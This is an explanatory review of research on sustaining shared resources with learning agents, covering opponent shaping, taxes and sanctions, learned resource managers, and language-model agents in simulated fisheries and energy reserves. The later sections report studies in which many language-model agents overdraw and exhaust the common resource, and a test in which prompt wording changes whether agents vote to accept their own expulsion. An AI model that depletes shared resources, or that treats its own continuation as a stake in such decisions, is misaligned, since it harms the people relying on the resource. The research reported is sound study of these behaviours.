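Agents that coordinate by a calendar don't need honest scores, messages or a way to tell each other apart, but they must have learned the same routine together. Danassis and colleagues trained every group as a whole and did not test what happens when a newcomer ignores the signal.

The equations of their model can be used to estimate the effect of cheating. Suppose each agent in the group of four, at an abundance of 0.5, fishes at an effort of 0.7 on its turn and rests otherwise. If one agent starts fishing at 0.35 when it should be resting, it catches about 21% more once the stock has settled at its new level. The partner that shares its turn catches 22% less, and the other two each catch 14% less.

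A cruder form of cheating could destroy the fishery. If one agent fished at full effort in every step while the others kept to their routine, the stock would eventually shrink by about 17% every two steps. The cheating agent would lose its income too, so a far-sighted agent wouldn't do this, but a newcomer that planned to leave might.

The other agents have no good response. Each sees only that its own catch has fallen, which any of the others could have caused. If they fish harder to make up for the loss, the stock shrinks faster. The calendar coordinates agents that would otherwise interfere with one another's learning. It doesn't remove the reward for taking more than one's turn, so a real fishery would still need the monitors and penalties that Ostrom found in long-lived arrangements.

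### Taking account of how others learn

An independent learner adjusts to the other agents but ignores that they are adjusting to it. In the two-user game, suppose one agent always copies what its neighbour did last season. A neighbour that keeps taking 4 then earns 16 per season, and one that keeps taking 3 earns 18, so the neighbour can learn by trial and error to take less. The copying agent also benefits, but only because its neighbour later learned to take less, and an ordinary learning rule does not credit the copying agent's earlier choices for that change.

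Opponent shaping is the name for methods that do give such credit. The first, known as LOLA, appeared in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts the next learning step of the other agent and changes its own behaviour so that it will do well after that step. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is for an agent than what the agent would expect on average in that situation. In place of its own advantage, the agent learns from

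own advantage now + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage now)

The past advantages are discounted, γ is the discount factor, and β sets how much the second term matters.

Suppose that leaving an apple has an advantage of −0.5 for an agent and +0.6 for its neighbour, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the agent has done well so far and its past advantages add up to 2, the result is −0.5 + 0.99 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.69, so training makes it more likely to leave the apple. If it has done badly and the sum is −2, the result is −1.69, and training makes it less likely to leave the apple. The agent's restraint thus comes to depend on how well it has done with the others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

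The formula assumes that the other agents try to maximise their own returns and that they choose an action more often the more valuable it is to them. An opponent that never changes its behaviour can't learn from the agent's responses, although the agent can still learn not to let it take advantage. In a bargaining game, Duque and colleagues' agents cooperated with one another and avoided being exploited by an opponent that always demanded as much as possible. Agents trained to maximise joint income also did well with one another, but selfish agents exploited them.

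### Advantage alignment in a harvesting game

Duque and colleagues also tested their method in Commons Harvest: Open, the Melting Pot game with no rooms to defend. They trained five copies of the current agent alongside two of its earlier versions, then tested five copies with two agents that overharvest. This tested the method directly against exploiters, which the reputation and calendar experiments did not do.

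The five copies scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is the return of a random agent and 1 is that of a baseline agent trained for a billion steps. None of the other methods averaged more than 0.94. Following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, the researchers took the best of ten training runs, so the score shows what the method can achieve, not what a typical run would produce. The agents still damaged the resource. In the episode the researchers illustrate, they kept two of the six apple bushes alive for longer than agents trained by other methods did.

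What the agents learned depended on β, again judging by the best of ten runs for each value:

| β | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ate apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | Guarded a bush with the beam and ate from it with moderate restraint |
| 2 | Moved around the bushes on fixed routes and left some apples on each |

The agents that guarded bushes had the best test score. Those with fixed routes earned the most when everyone behaved as they did, but they were exploited by greedy agents and did poorly in the test. As in the original commons game, the behaviour that worked against overharvesters relied on keeping them away from the apples.

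These results also weaken the distinction between changing how agents learn and changing their rewards. Each agent's reward is still its own harvest, and the formula comes from an attempt to maximise that harvest. But during training the agent also takes account of the others' gains, with a weight, β, that the designer has to tune. Agents were greedy when the weight was low, and when it was high they showed restraint that others could exploit, much as with the social rewards in the apple game. An owner who worries about being the only one to adopt a concerned agent would have the same worry about an agent trained with a β of 2.

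Like inequity aversion, the method needs the other agents' rewards, or a good estimate of them, which competing firms may not want to share. In the version for larger groups, the learning rule multiplies the agent's own past advantages by the sum of everyone else's current ones, so it doesn't distinguish a neighbour that stripped a bush from one that held back. Agents with a memory, like those in this test, can still learn to treat the two differently.

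Later work applies the method beyond harvesting games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the same formula for investment decisions, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models.

### Cooperation from attempts at extortion

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar effect without a special formula. Its explanation begins with extortion, which here means rewarding another agent's restraint just enough to sustain it while taking the larger share.

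In the two-user game, an extorting agent might always take 4 after its neighbour takes 4, but take 3 only half the time after its neighbour takes 3. The neighbour then earns 16.5 on average by always taking 3, slightly more than the 16 it would get by always taking 4. If it learns from experience, it will settle on restraint, and the extorting agent will earn an average of 19.

When two such agents meet, both soon take 4 every season, because neither forgives a harvest of 4. Each then earns 16. Each could earn 16.5 by consistently holding back, so both have a reason to show more restraint. Once both always hold back and stop taking advantage of each other, each earns 18.

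Weis and colleagues trained agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent with a randomly chosen fixed strategy. Agents had to work out which kind they faced from the opponent's moves. They learned to adapt within a single game, which made them open to extortion. Pairs of learners then moved from mutual extortion to cooperation. This happened with both the researchers' own training method and a standard one.

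Cooperation collapsed when agents trained only against another learner, and also when the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing. Knowing the opponent's identity removed the need to study its behaviour and respond to it. Reputation systems depend on agents recognising one another, but these agents need repeated contact instead, because they have to see several moves before they can adapt.

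Training against many strategies should also help agents deal with newcomers. Agents that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent and find the best response to it during a game. The best response to an opponent that always defects is to defect too, so such a newcomer couldn't exploit these agents for long.

A cheat is harder to punish in a larger group because retaliation also hurts the users who cooperate. Suppose four users play the harvesting game from the first section, where each unit is worth 12 minus the total harvest. If each takes 1.5, they all earn 9. If one starts taking 3, that user earns 13.5 and the others drop to 6.75. If a second user retaliates by also taking 3, the cheat's income falls back to 9, but the two users who kept to 1.5 now earn only 4.5 each. Weis and colleagues' agents never faced this problem because they played in pairs. A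 beam avoids it by hitting only the agent in its path, which may be one reason guarding the bushes worked so well in Commons Harvest.

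## Can a manager keep the resource alive without changing what users want?

An authority can penalize a cheat without hurting the users who kept to the agreement, which users can't do if they punish the cheat by overfishing in return. It can tax catches, set quotas or decide how much each user receives, while the users go on pursuing their own gain. In the most thorough test with people, groups earned much more under a manager that had learned its policy by trial and error than under simple rules. But the players could take only what the manager gave them, and few fisheries managers have that much control.

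### A tax is also a change in reward

A learning algorithm treats a tax as one more term in its reward. Suppose an authority charges 3 per unit harvested in the two-user game, where each user earns its own harvest × (12 − total harvest). A selfish user's best harvest drops from (12 − x2)/2 to (9 − x2)/2, where x2 is the other user's harvest. Each user then takes 3 units instead of 4, which maximises their joint earnings. This is a Pigovian tax, a charge equal to the harm that a choice does to others. The harm here is 3 because an extra unit lowers the value of each of the other user's 3 units by 1.

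Instead of taxing agents, a designer could get the same harvests by subtracting 3 per unit from each agent's training reward. *LOPT* (2023) trains a planner to set taxes and allowances for learning agents, and treats both as a form of reward shaping. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the more general point that reward design and mechanism design, the branch of economics that writes rules for self-interested people, are two views of the same problem.

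Without a tax, an owner can earn more by removing the penalty from its agent's training reward. A tax makes the owner pay for every extra unit, so an agent that maximises its owner's income holds back even without the penalty.

But somebody must have the power to impose the tax, and must measure harvests and collect the money. The planner in *LOPT* can measure harvests easily because it observes the full state of the game and every agent's action at every step. A fisheries ministry can't observe a real fishery that completely.

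The authority also has to decide what to do with the revenue. In the example, each user pays 9 in tax and keeps 9, less than the 16 it would earn without the tax. If the authority passes each user's payment to the other, both end up with 18. Splitting the revenue equally would weaken the tax, because each user would get back half of its own payment. The authority would then have to charge 6 per unit to have the same effect.

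In a fishery, the right tax changes with the size of the stock. *Rational taxation in an open access fishery model* (2016) considers harvesters who look only at their present profit. The regulator taxes fishing at the marginal value of the stock, which is how much the best attainable future income would fall if there were slightly fewer fish. The harvesters remain short-sighted, but the tax leads them to behave almost as a far-sighted planner would want. The regulator can get as close to the optimum as desired by reviewing the tax at suitable intervals rather than continuously, but must know the size of the stock and how it grows.

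A manager might learn some of this by trial and error. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021) uses deep reinforcement learning to train a policymaker that sets prices for independent learners. In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024), a planner picks one of 22 rates for each of seven tax brackets while the agents learn how to respond. Like an independent learner, the planner then has difficulty learning because the agents around it keep changing.

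### When does cheating stop paying?

A user who can hide part of the catch escapes the tax, and one who can land fish unseen escapes a quota. Li and colleagues give the condition for deterring such a user:

detection probability × sanction > gain from cheating

In the two-user game, a user gains 2 by taking 4 against a restrained partner. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of just over 4 is enough to deter this. If they catch one in ten, the fine must exceed 20, which is more than a user earns in a season. With four users, one that takes 3 instead of 1.5 gains 4.5, so if inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 45, five times an honest user's income. Many users could not pay that much, but frequent inspection allows much smaller fines.

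The condition treats the detection probability as fixed, but it may depend on the fine. Li and colleagues describe an irrigation game by Weissing and Ostrom in which an upstream farmer can steal water and a downstream farmer can keep watch, at some cost. Usually neither settles on doing the same thing every time. If a caught thief keeps the water and pays the fine, the equilibrium works out as

- chance of monitoring = gain from theft / (detection rate × fine)
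- chance of theft = cost of monitoring / (detection rate × reward for catching a thief)

where the detection rate is the chance that a farmer who is watching notices a theft. With a gain of 2, a detection rate of 0.5 and a fine of 8, the downstream farmer watches half the time. If the fine doubles, the farmer watches only a quarter of the time, and theft stays exactly as common as before. Cheaper monitoring or a larger reward for catching thieves would reduce it.

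An authority can avoid this by paying inspectors to keep to a fixed schedule. Users in a large group are unlikely to inspect each other unpaid, since anyone who does puts in all the effort of watching but gets only a small part of the benefit. Inspectors also make mistakes, which is a reason to start with small penalties and raise them for repeat offenders, as Ostrom's long-lived groups did.

Suggesting a sustainable harvest takes far less effort than enforcing one, but the effect doesn't seem to last. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people in a resource game a default amount to extract. A low default reduced extraction for a while, but the groups later took as much as groups with no default.

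### A manager that controls the pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a manager with direct control over the resource. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round the manager divides some or all of it among them. Each player pays back as much as they like and keeps the rest as income. The repayments grow by 40%, so

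next pool = pool − amount allocated + 1.4 × amount paid back

up to the maximum of 200. An empty pool can't recover.

If the manager hands out everything, the pool survives if the players pay back 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive. From a full pool, each player receives 50 and keeps about 14. If two players instead pay back nothing and the other two pay back 14 and 28, the pool drops from 200 to 58.8 in one round.

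The researchers compared three fixed rules. The equal rule gives each player a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule divides the pool in proportion to what each player repaid in the previous round, and the mixed rule averages the two.

Under the equal rule, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool but gets only 0.35 of that in the next round. Under the proportional rule, the player gets back all 1.4, as long as the pool stays below its maximum. By these equations, the proportional rule turns the pool into four private accounts that grow at 40% per round. This removes the reason to free-ride, but it also removes most of the sharing. A player who returns nothing in one round never receives anything again.

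Training a manager takes far more games than people can play, so the researchers first used 537 games with human players to train neural networks to imitate them. These networks predict how much a person pays back, given the offers, everyone's last repayments and the size of the pool. Another network then managed these virtual players and learned by reinforcement learning to maximise the total they kept over 40 rounds, with no reward for equality.

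The test used 160 new groups of people, 40 for each rule. Inequality in the table is the Gini coefficient, so lower is more equal:

| Manager | Inequality | Games lasting 40 rounds | Games lasting 40 rounds with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

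The last entry is uncertain because the paper gives 55% "of these", meaning the games that lasted, which would be 36% of all games. But 26 of the 40 games lasted (65%), and 55% of 26 isn't a whole number. The 55% may instead refer to all 40 games, since that gives exactly 22.

Groups with the learned manager kept about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because most of those groups exhausted the pool early and everyone earned little. The learned manager did not keep the pool alive significantly longer than the proportional rule did. Its advantage was that it kept more people in the game, whereas the proportional rule often left a single player maintaining the pool for their own use.

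### What the manager does when the pool is low

When the pool was low, the learned manager gave most of it to players who had been contributing back to it. As the pool filled, the manager divided it more equally. The researchers confirmed this in an earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), by giving the manager false readings of the pool's size in games with virtual players. When the reading was a tenth of the true size, the manager allocated much as the proportional rule would. When the reading was too high, its offers became more equal.

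It also forgave players who defected. It typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer, so they had something to give back. The proportional rule is closer to grim trigger because it has no forgiveness mechanism.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule with the same pattern. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on the equal share is

(pool / 200)^22

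This weight is about 10% when the pool is at 180 and reaches 50% only at about 194, so the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. Simulations showed that an earlier switch did worse because players who came back while the pool was small got too little to take a real part in the game.

In a second experiment with people, this simple rule and the learned manager both produced more income than the proportional rule and did not differ significantly from each other. The simple rule was the most equal of the three. The researchers then retrained the manager on the larger set of human games they now had. The retrained manager earned groups somewhat more than the simple rule did, but again less equally.

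Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the learned manager, and more of them wanted to play under it again. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the learned manager, because players read an explanation of how the simple rule worked but were told only what the learned manager was meant to achieve. Still, players may have had reason to complain, because the learned managers were more likely than the simple rule to exclude someone who had just made a sizeable repayment.

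### Could users game it?

Short exclusions may not deter a calculating player. Suppose a full pool gives everyone 50 and cooperators keep 14. A player who keeps all 50 gains 36 at once and loses 14 for each round of exclusion. Because detection is certain here, the deterrence condition only requires that the player lose more than 36 through exclusion. Three rounds are enough, but one or two are not, unless damage to the pool makes up the difference. A player who discovered that the manager forgave quickly could keep all 50, wait out the exclusion and return.

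People did not learn to do this over a few games. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row with the same members. Their income rose from the first game to the third with the retrained manager but fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had been told that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29%.

That result is encouraging, but three games give players far less time to find the manager's weaknesses than the thousands of episodes learning agents train for. The manager had also trained only with imitations of people, and these imitations did not change their behavior while it learned. A better test for software agents would be to train selfish learners against the finished manager with no set limit on training time, then retrain the manager and repeat.

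Users could also game a manager by misreporting. Mechanism designers call a rule incentive compatible if telling the truth is each user's best choice. Koster and colleagues didn't need such a rule because their software recorded every repayment. A manager that relies on fishers' logbooks needs either such a rule or inspectors.

### Many local pools

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the problem to 50 simulated individuals on a network. Each has a local pool that it shares with its neighbours, four on average, so the pools overlap. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools, and defectors contribute nothing. Each pool grows by 50%, up to a limit, and the manager divides it among its members. Individuals who hold too little can't contribute even if they would otherwise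 cooperate.

The individuals imitate rather than plan. In each round, each one looks at a random neighbour and copies its strategy with a probability that depends on how much more the neighbour earned. The probability is 50% if they earned the same and 88% if the neighbour earned 2 more.

Equal division drove cooperation and resources to almost zero. Proportional division kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, because defectors became too poor ever to contribute again. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the learned manager raised cooperation to nearly 100% over 200 rounds, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

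All eight training runs failed when the manager started from scratch, and all eight failed when it began by imitating the equal and proportional rules. When it also imitated Koster and colleagues' simple rule, seven of eight runs succeeded. The imitation stopped halfway through training, so the manager could still improve on the rules it had imitated, but it did not discover the solution on its own.

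It was also less reliable outside its training conditions. In 20,000-round runs on new networks, it did well at first on two of the four network types, but cooperation then declined and inequality rose. A simplified version of its policy, which takes account of how many neighbours each pool's owner has, held up better. It protects the holdings of poorly connected individuals, mostly rewards contributions at intermediate levels of connection, and shares more equally around rich hubs. Its Gini coefficient on the hub networks was 0.28, about the same as when everyone cooperates and every pool is split equally. The remaining inequality seems to come from the network itself, since hubs belong to more pools.

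The two learned managers treated extreme scarcity differently. Koster and colleagues' manager became stricter as the pool shrank. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, Oin and colleagues' manager was most generous to the poorest groups. About 40% of its allocation to those groups followed the equal rule, compared with 4% for groups that were slightly better off. Destitute individuals in this game can't contribute, so cutting them off would deprive the pool of future contributors. I would not treat either policy as a general rule for managing a depleted fishery.

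### Whose welfare, and with whose consent?

Both managers maximised a total or an average, and neither one's reward depended directly on how it was divided. Oin and colleagues point out that high average resources can coexist with great inequality, so the fairness they observed is not guaranteed. When Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to their manager's reward in simulations, incomes became more equal but the total fell. Somebody has to choose the size of that penalty, because training cannot determine what it should be.

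Users may also refuse to take part. A rule is individually rational if taking part leaves each user at least as well off as staying out. The tax of 3 in the two-user game meets this condition only if enough of the revenue goes back to the users. Consent can also affect behaviour, as the earlier laboratory study of voting and enforcement suggested. In previous work on a different game, Koster and colleagues trained a manager to win players' votes, whereas their newer manager maximised players' income regardless of whether they approved.

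The stakes in these experiments were small. A point was worth 0.8 pence, so a player who kept a whole allocation of 50 points instead of 14 gained at most about 29 pence. Participants were online workers in Britain and the United States, and the session took 15 to 35 minutes. A fishing skipper with a loan to repay has far more reason than these players to look for a way around the rules.

The game also left out enforcement, the hardest part of managing a fishery. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their players could not draw freely from the pool and only decided how much of a set allocation to return. This amounts to a quota that nobody can exceed. At sea, fishers take the fish first and the authority finds out later, if at all, so management again depends on detection and sanctions.

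Fishers are also used to catching a given amount, whereas the players started with nothing to lose. Li and colleagues describe research suggesting that people feel a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain, and that they take risks to avoid a sure loss. A fisher facing a sure cut in income may prefer to keep fishing and gamble that the stock will hold. This resistance would be strongest in a declining fishery, where a manager most needs to cut catches.

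## Do language-model agents sustain a shared resource?

A language-model agent runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of writing to continue a piece of text. Its owner can state its aim in a sentence, whereas an authority that regulates fishers has to work with the aims they already have. Since 2024, researchers have put groups of these agents in charge of simulated fisheries, pastures and energy reserves. Most of the 2024 models exhausted the resource. Several newer models sustain it when there is enough for everyone, but groups still usually fail when there isn't.

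### How the games are run

In each round, a program sends every agent a prompt describing the agent's role, the current stock and how the stock regrows. The agent replies with the amount it wants to take. The program subtracts the harvests, calculates how much the remaining stock regrows and includes the new total in the next prompt. In some versions, the agents also talk between harvests.

The language model itself does not change during the game, so an agent can adapt only by using the information in its prompt about earlier rounds. Researchers record its harvest as a score but do not use it as a training reward. Perolat and colleagues' agents emptied their map for hundreds of episodes before the apples recovered, while a language-model agent usually gets a single attempt of 12 or 24 rounds. Its behaviour depends on its instructions and on its earlier training, which probably included many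 accounts of overfishing.

### GovSim and the models of 2024

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these games, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk freely. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Otherwise the game lasts 12 months.

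A full lake can support a catch of 50 tons per month, or 10 per agent. If one agent takes 11, 49 tons remain and the next month starts with 98. The group then has to take 48 tons instead of 50 to refill the lake. The agent has gained 1 ton, and its share of the group's 2-ton loss is only 0.4 tons, so it benefits from overfishing slightly. It does not benefit from taking everything. If its four partners take 10 tons each in the first month and it takes the remaining 60, it ends the year with 60 tons when it could have caught 120.

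Most models did something close to that anyway. Each one played 15 games, five in each of three scenarios:

| Model | Games that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

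In the other two scenarios, the agents are shepherds sharing a pasture or factory owners polluting a river. All three scenarios use the same equations, so a Q-learner given only the numbers could not distinguish between them. The language models did better with the fishery. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier to reason about because it involves only fish, while the others involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

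### Talking, and asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Removing the discussions increased over-use by 22% among the four models that had survived most often. This measure is crude because it counts a harvest as over-use only if one agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take. Five agents that each took 15 tons from a full lake would remove an unsustainable 75 tons, but none of their catches would count as over-use. The agents used their discussions mainly to negotiate and share information. Only about 1% of what they said concerned excusing or punishing behaviour, so these groups had little of the enforcement that Ostrom found in lasting fisheries.

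Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, games lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

This is weaker evidence for moral reasoning than it looks, because the sentence also gave the agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate. In separate tests, the models chose a sustainable harvest at most 30% of the time when they decided alone, and those that calculated the limit more accurately tended to survive longer. Larger models may be better at both, but failing to work out the limit could still explain much of the early failure. A fairer test would give one group only the number and another only the moral question.

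### Do newer models do better?

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a similar fishery with eight models from 2025 and 2026. It has the same capacity and regrowth, and the agents can talk. But each agent also needs 7 units per round, and one that falls short and has no savings leaves the game for good. Five agents therefore need 35 units, well below the sustainable 50. Each model played five games:

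| Model | Fishery lasted 12 rounds | It lasted and nobody starved | Rounds in which the group took over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 23% |
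| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Overall, the fishery survived in 72.5% of games, compared with 53% for the best model of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Rehm used only the fishery, the scenario in which the older models did best, and because the survival requirement suggests a safe catch. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups used exactly 70% of the sustainable harvest and divided it equally, as would happen if every agent took 7 each round. These agents may have taken the right number from their instructions without working out what the lake could support.

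Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way. Its groups never took more than 50, so the lake refilled after every round, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end because the others had starved. Most models in the table are the smaller versions in their families, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

Newer models also remain sensitive to the wording of the game. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had a mid-sized Qwen 3.5 model play GovSim without any discussion, 50 times per scenario. They varied only the instructions on how to reason before choosing a harvest. The table shows how many of the 12 months the resource survived on average:

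| What the agents had to do before choosing | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about what they observe | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict the others' next harvests | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Infer the others' intentions and plan around them | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Work out a division for the whole team | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

Agents were often worse at sustaining the resource when they thought about the other agents. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. In the pollution scenario, agents that inferred one another's intentions used up the river in the first month of every game.

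The last row is the researchers' own method. It has each agent first consider whether its role already gives it a separate part of the work or whether the agents' claims overlap, and then whether the task requires the agents to act together, divide something up or take turns. When the researchers removed the first step, average survival across the three scenarios fell from 10.2 months to 7.0, because the agents divided up the entire stock instead of the sustainable harvest.

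The method doesn't explicitly tell the agents to care about the resource, but it asks them for a division of labour for the whole team. This invites them to treat the others as teammates, so the method may change their aim as well as their reasoning.

GovSim's regrowth rule also makes the stock unusually easy to sustain, since a group that takes half the fish can always continue. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) instead multiplies the remaining stock by a random factor between 1 and 3 in each cycle. If a group took half the stock, regrowth would then fail to restore it whenever the factor was below 2, which is half the time.

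### Draining an energy reserve

Unlike GovSim's agents, those in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cannot talk to one another after each harvest. Four agents act as households that generate electricity by day and need more than they generate at night. Each can store energy in its own battery, contribute some to a shared reserve, draw from that reserve or switch off part of its demand. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and regrows logistically, so it grows fastest when half full. The grid meets any remaining demand at a high cost.

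Each agent's goal, set in its prompt, is to maintain its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use of the reserve reduces the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve it. The agents see the state of the reserve and their own meters but not what the others did, and they are not told that the run will end after 24 rounds.

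After using their own energy, the four households together need 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve. The researchers kept this need fixed and varied how fast the reserve regrows. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level. They ran each model ten times per condition:

| Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
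|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.0 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

In the first two rows, the households can take everything they need without running the reserve down, so these results are not evidence of restraint. Once preserving the reserve required the agents to give something up, all three models overdrew. At the slowest regrowth, the reserve ran out in 29 of the 30 runs, and the households used over 93% of the costly grid energy in the second half of the run.

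By the game's figures, each household could have kept the reserve going at the slowest regrowth by switching off only about half a kilowatt-hour per round, out of the 3 it was able to switch off. Grok's agents seem to have switched off nothing. Over the first 12 rounds they requested an average of 1.11 times the peak regrowth, which is exactly what households would request if they never cut back or contributed.

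Allowing the models more reasoning helped Gemini, reducing its gap from 0.46 to 0.10, but made no significant difference to the other two.

### Is this a failure of coordination?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a coordination failure, meaning that the agents' separate choices led to a bad outcome they could have avoided. To show that it was avoidable, they calculated two benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses a single policy for the whole group. In the other, each household looks after only its own supply. With a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks preserve the reserve.

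The selfish households deplete the reserve only if they care less about the future, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapse. With a discount factor of 0.90, their reserve gaps are 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions, close to those of Grok's agents. The researchers conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, although nobody had told the agents to be impatient.

The benchmark for selfish households is only approximate. It restricts them to policies that never change, and it counts an outcome as stable if no household could gain more than about 5% by deviating, so a modest temptation to overdraw may remain. The experiment also doesn't show that coordination was the difficulty. Agents that plan badly or only partly understand regrowth could produce the same pattern, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. A useful control would have one agent make the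 decisions for all four households. If it drained the reserve too, the problem would lie in its planning rather than in coordination.

### Agents that write their own laws

In Rehm's main experiment, the agents could coordinate by proposing laws after each harvest, written as short computer programs. A law could, for instance, cap catches, fine overharvesters, share out savings or expel a member. If a majority voted for a law, it ran automatically from then on.

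When fish were plentiful, the share of games in which the fishery lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had always exhausted the lake without laws, succeeded in four games out of five with them. The overall improvement was significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after Rehm's correction for testing six comparisons (p = 0.21).

Laws barely helped when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 56, so it can yield only 28 units per round, while five agents still need 35. The success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Four agents could live on 28 units, so expelling one would have been enough. The groups often proposed expulsions, but voters almost always refused. Of the 118 bills that visibly named someone to expel, 91 would have removed at least two agents, and only one of those passed.

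Agents voted very differently depending on how a bill appeared on the ballot. In a controlled test, they approved 8% of expulsions when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the same law would expel someone only in a later round. Showing them the law's full code did not remove the difference. A common reserve prevented much of the conflict. In groups that started with 100 units in a treasury, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units for 14 rounds, the success rate rose to 27.5%, and the groups that succeeded nearly always did so without anyone leaving.

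### Setting an agent's aim by instruction

The owner of a language-model agent may be able to change its aim with one sentence in the prompt, without a reward formula. Rehm tested the effect of such sentences by asking agents to vote on a law that would expel them. In the harshest fishery, 34% accepted their own removal when the prompt had no extra sentence, 91% when a sentence mentioned their duty to the community, and 2.5% when a sentence told them to act in their own interest. When fish were plentiful and leaving would have helped nobody, the extra sentences made little difference.

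These were votes on a single law, not harvests, so they don't show that a sentence about duty would sustain a fishery. The other studies don't test this directly either. The universalization prompt supplied a number along with the moral question, the team-based prompt changed how agents reasoned, and the energy experiment gave every agent the same self-interested aim. A direct test would repeat the energy game under scarcity and compare how much agents draw with and without a sentence asking them to value the reserve.

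Even if instructing agents to cooperate worked, rival owners would face the same temptation as in the earlier game between owners who choose rewards. Deleting an instruction is also easier than changing a training reward, so an owner's promise to tell an agent to cooperate would be hard to rely on.

### Training a moral aim into the model

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks, can give an agent an aim that its prompt doesn't mention. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes two rewards for doing this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

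- payoff from the game + 0.5 × a moral score for the action
- payoff from the game + 0.5 × a moral score for the reasoning behind it

Both resemble the mixed rewards from earlier sections, but use a moral judgment instead of the stock signal. In the second, another language model grades the reasoning, and the researchers have not checked its grades against human judgments. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of how a selfish or a moral player would choose. The selfish and moral versions behaved quite differently, though both sometimes chose actions that did not fit their stated beliefs.

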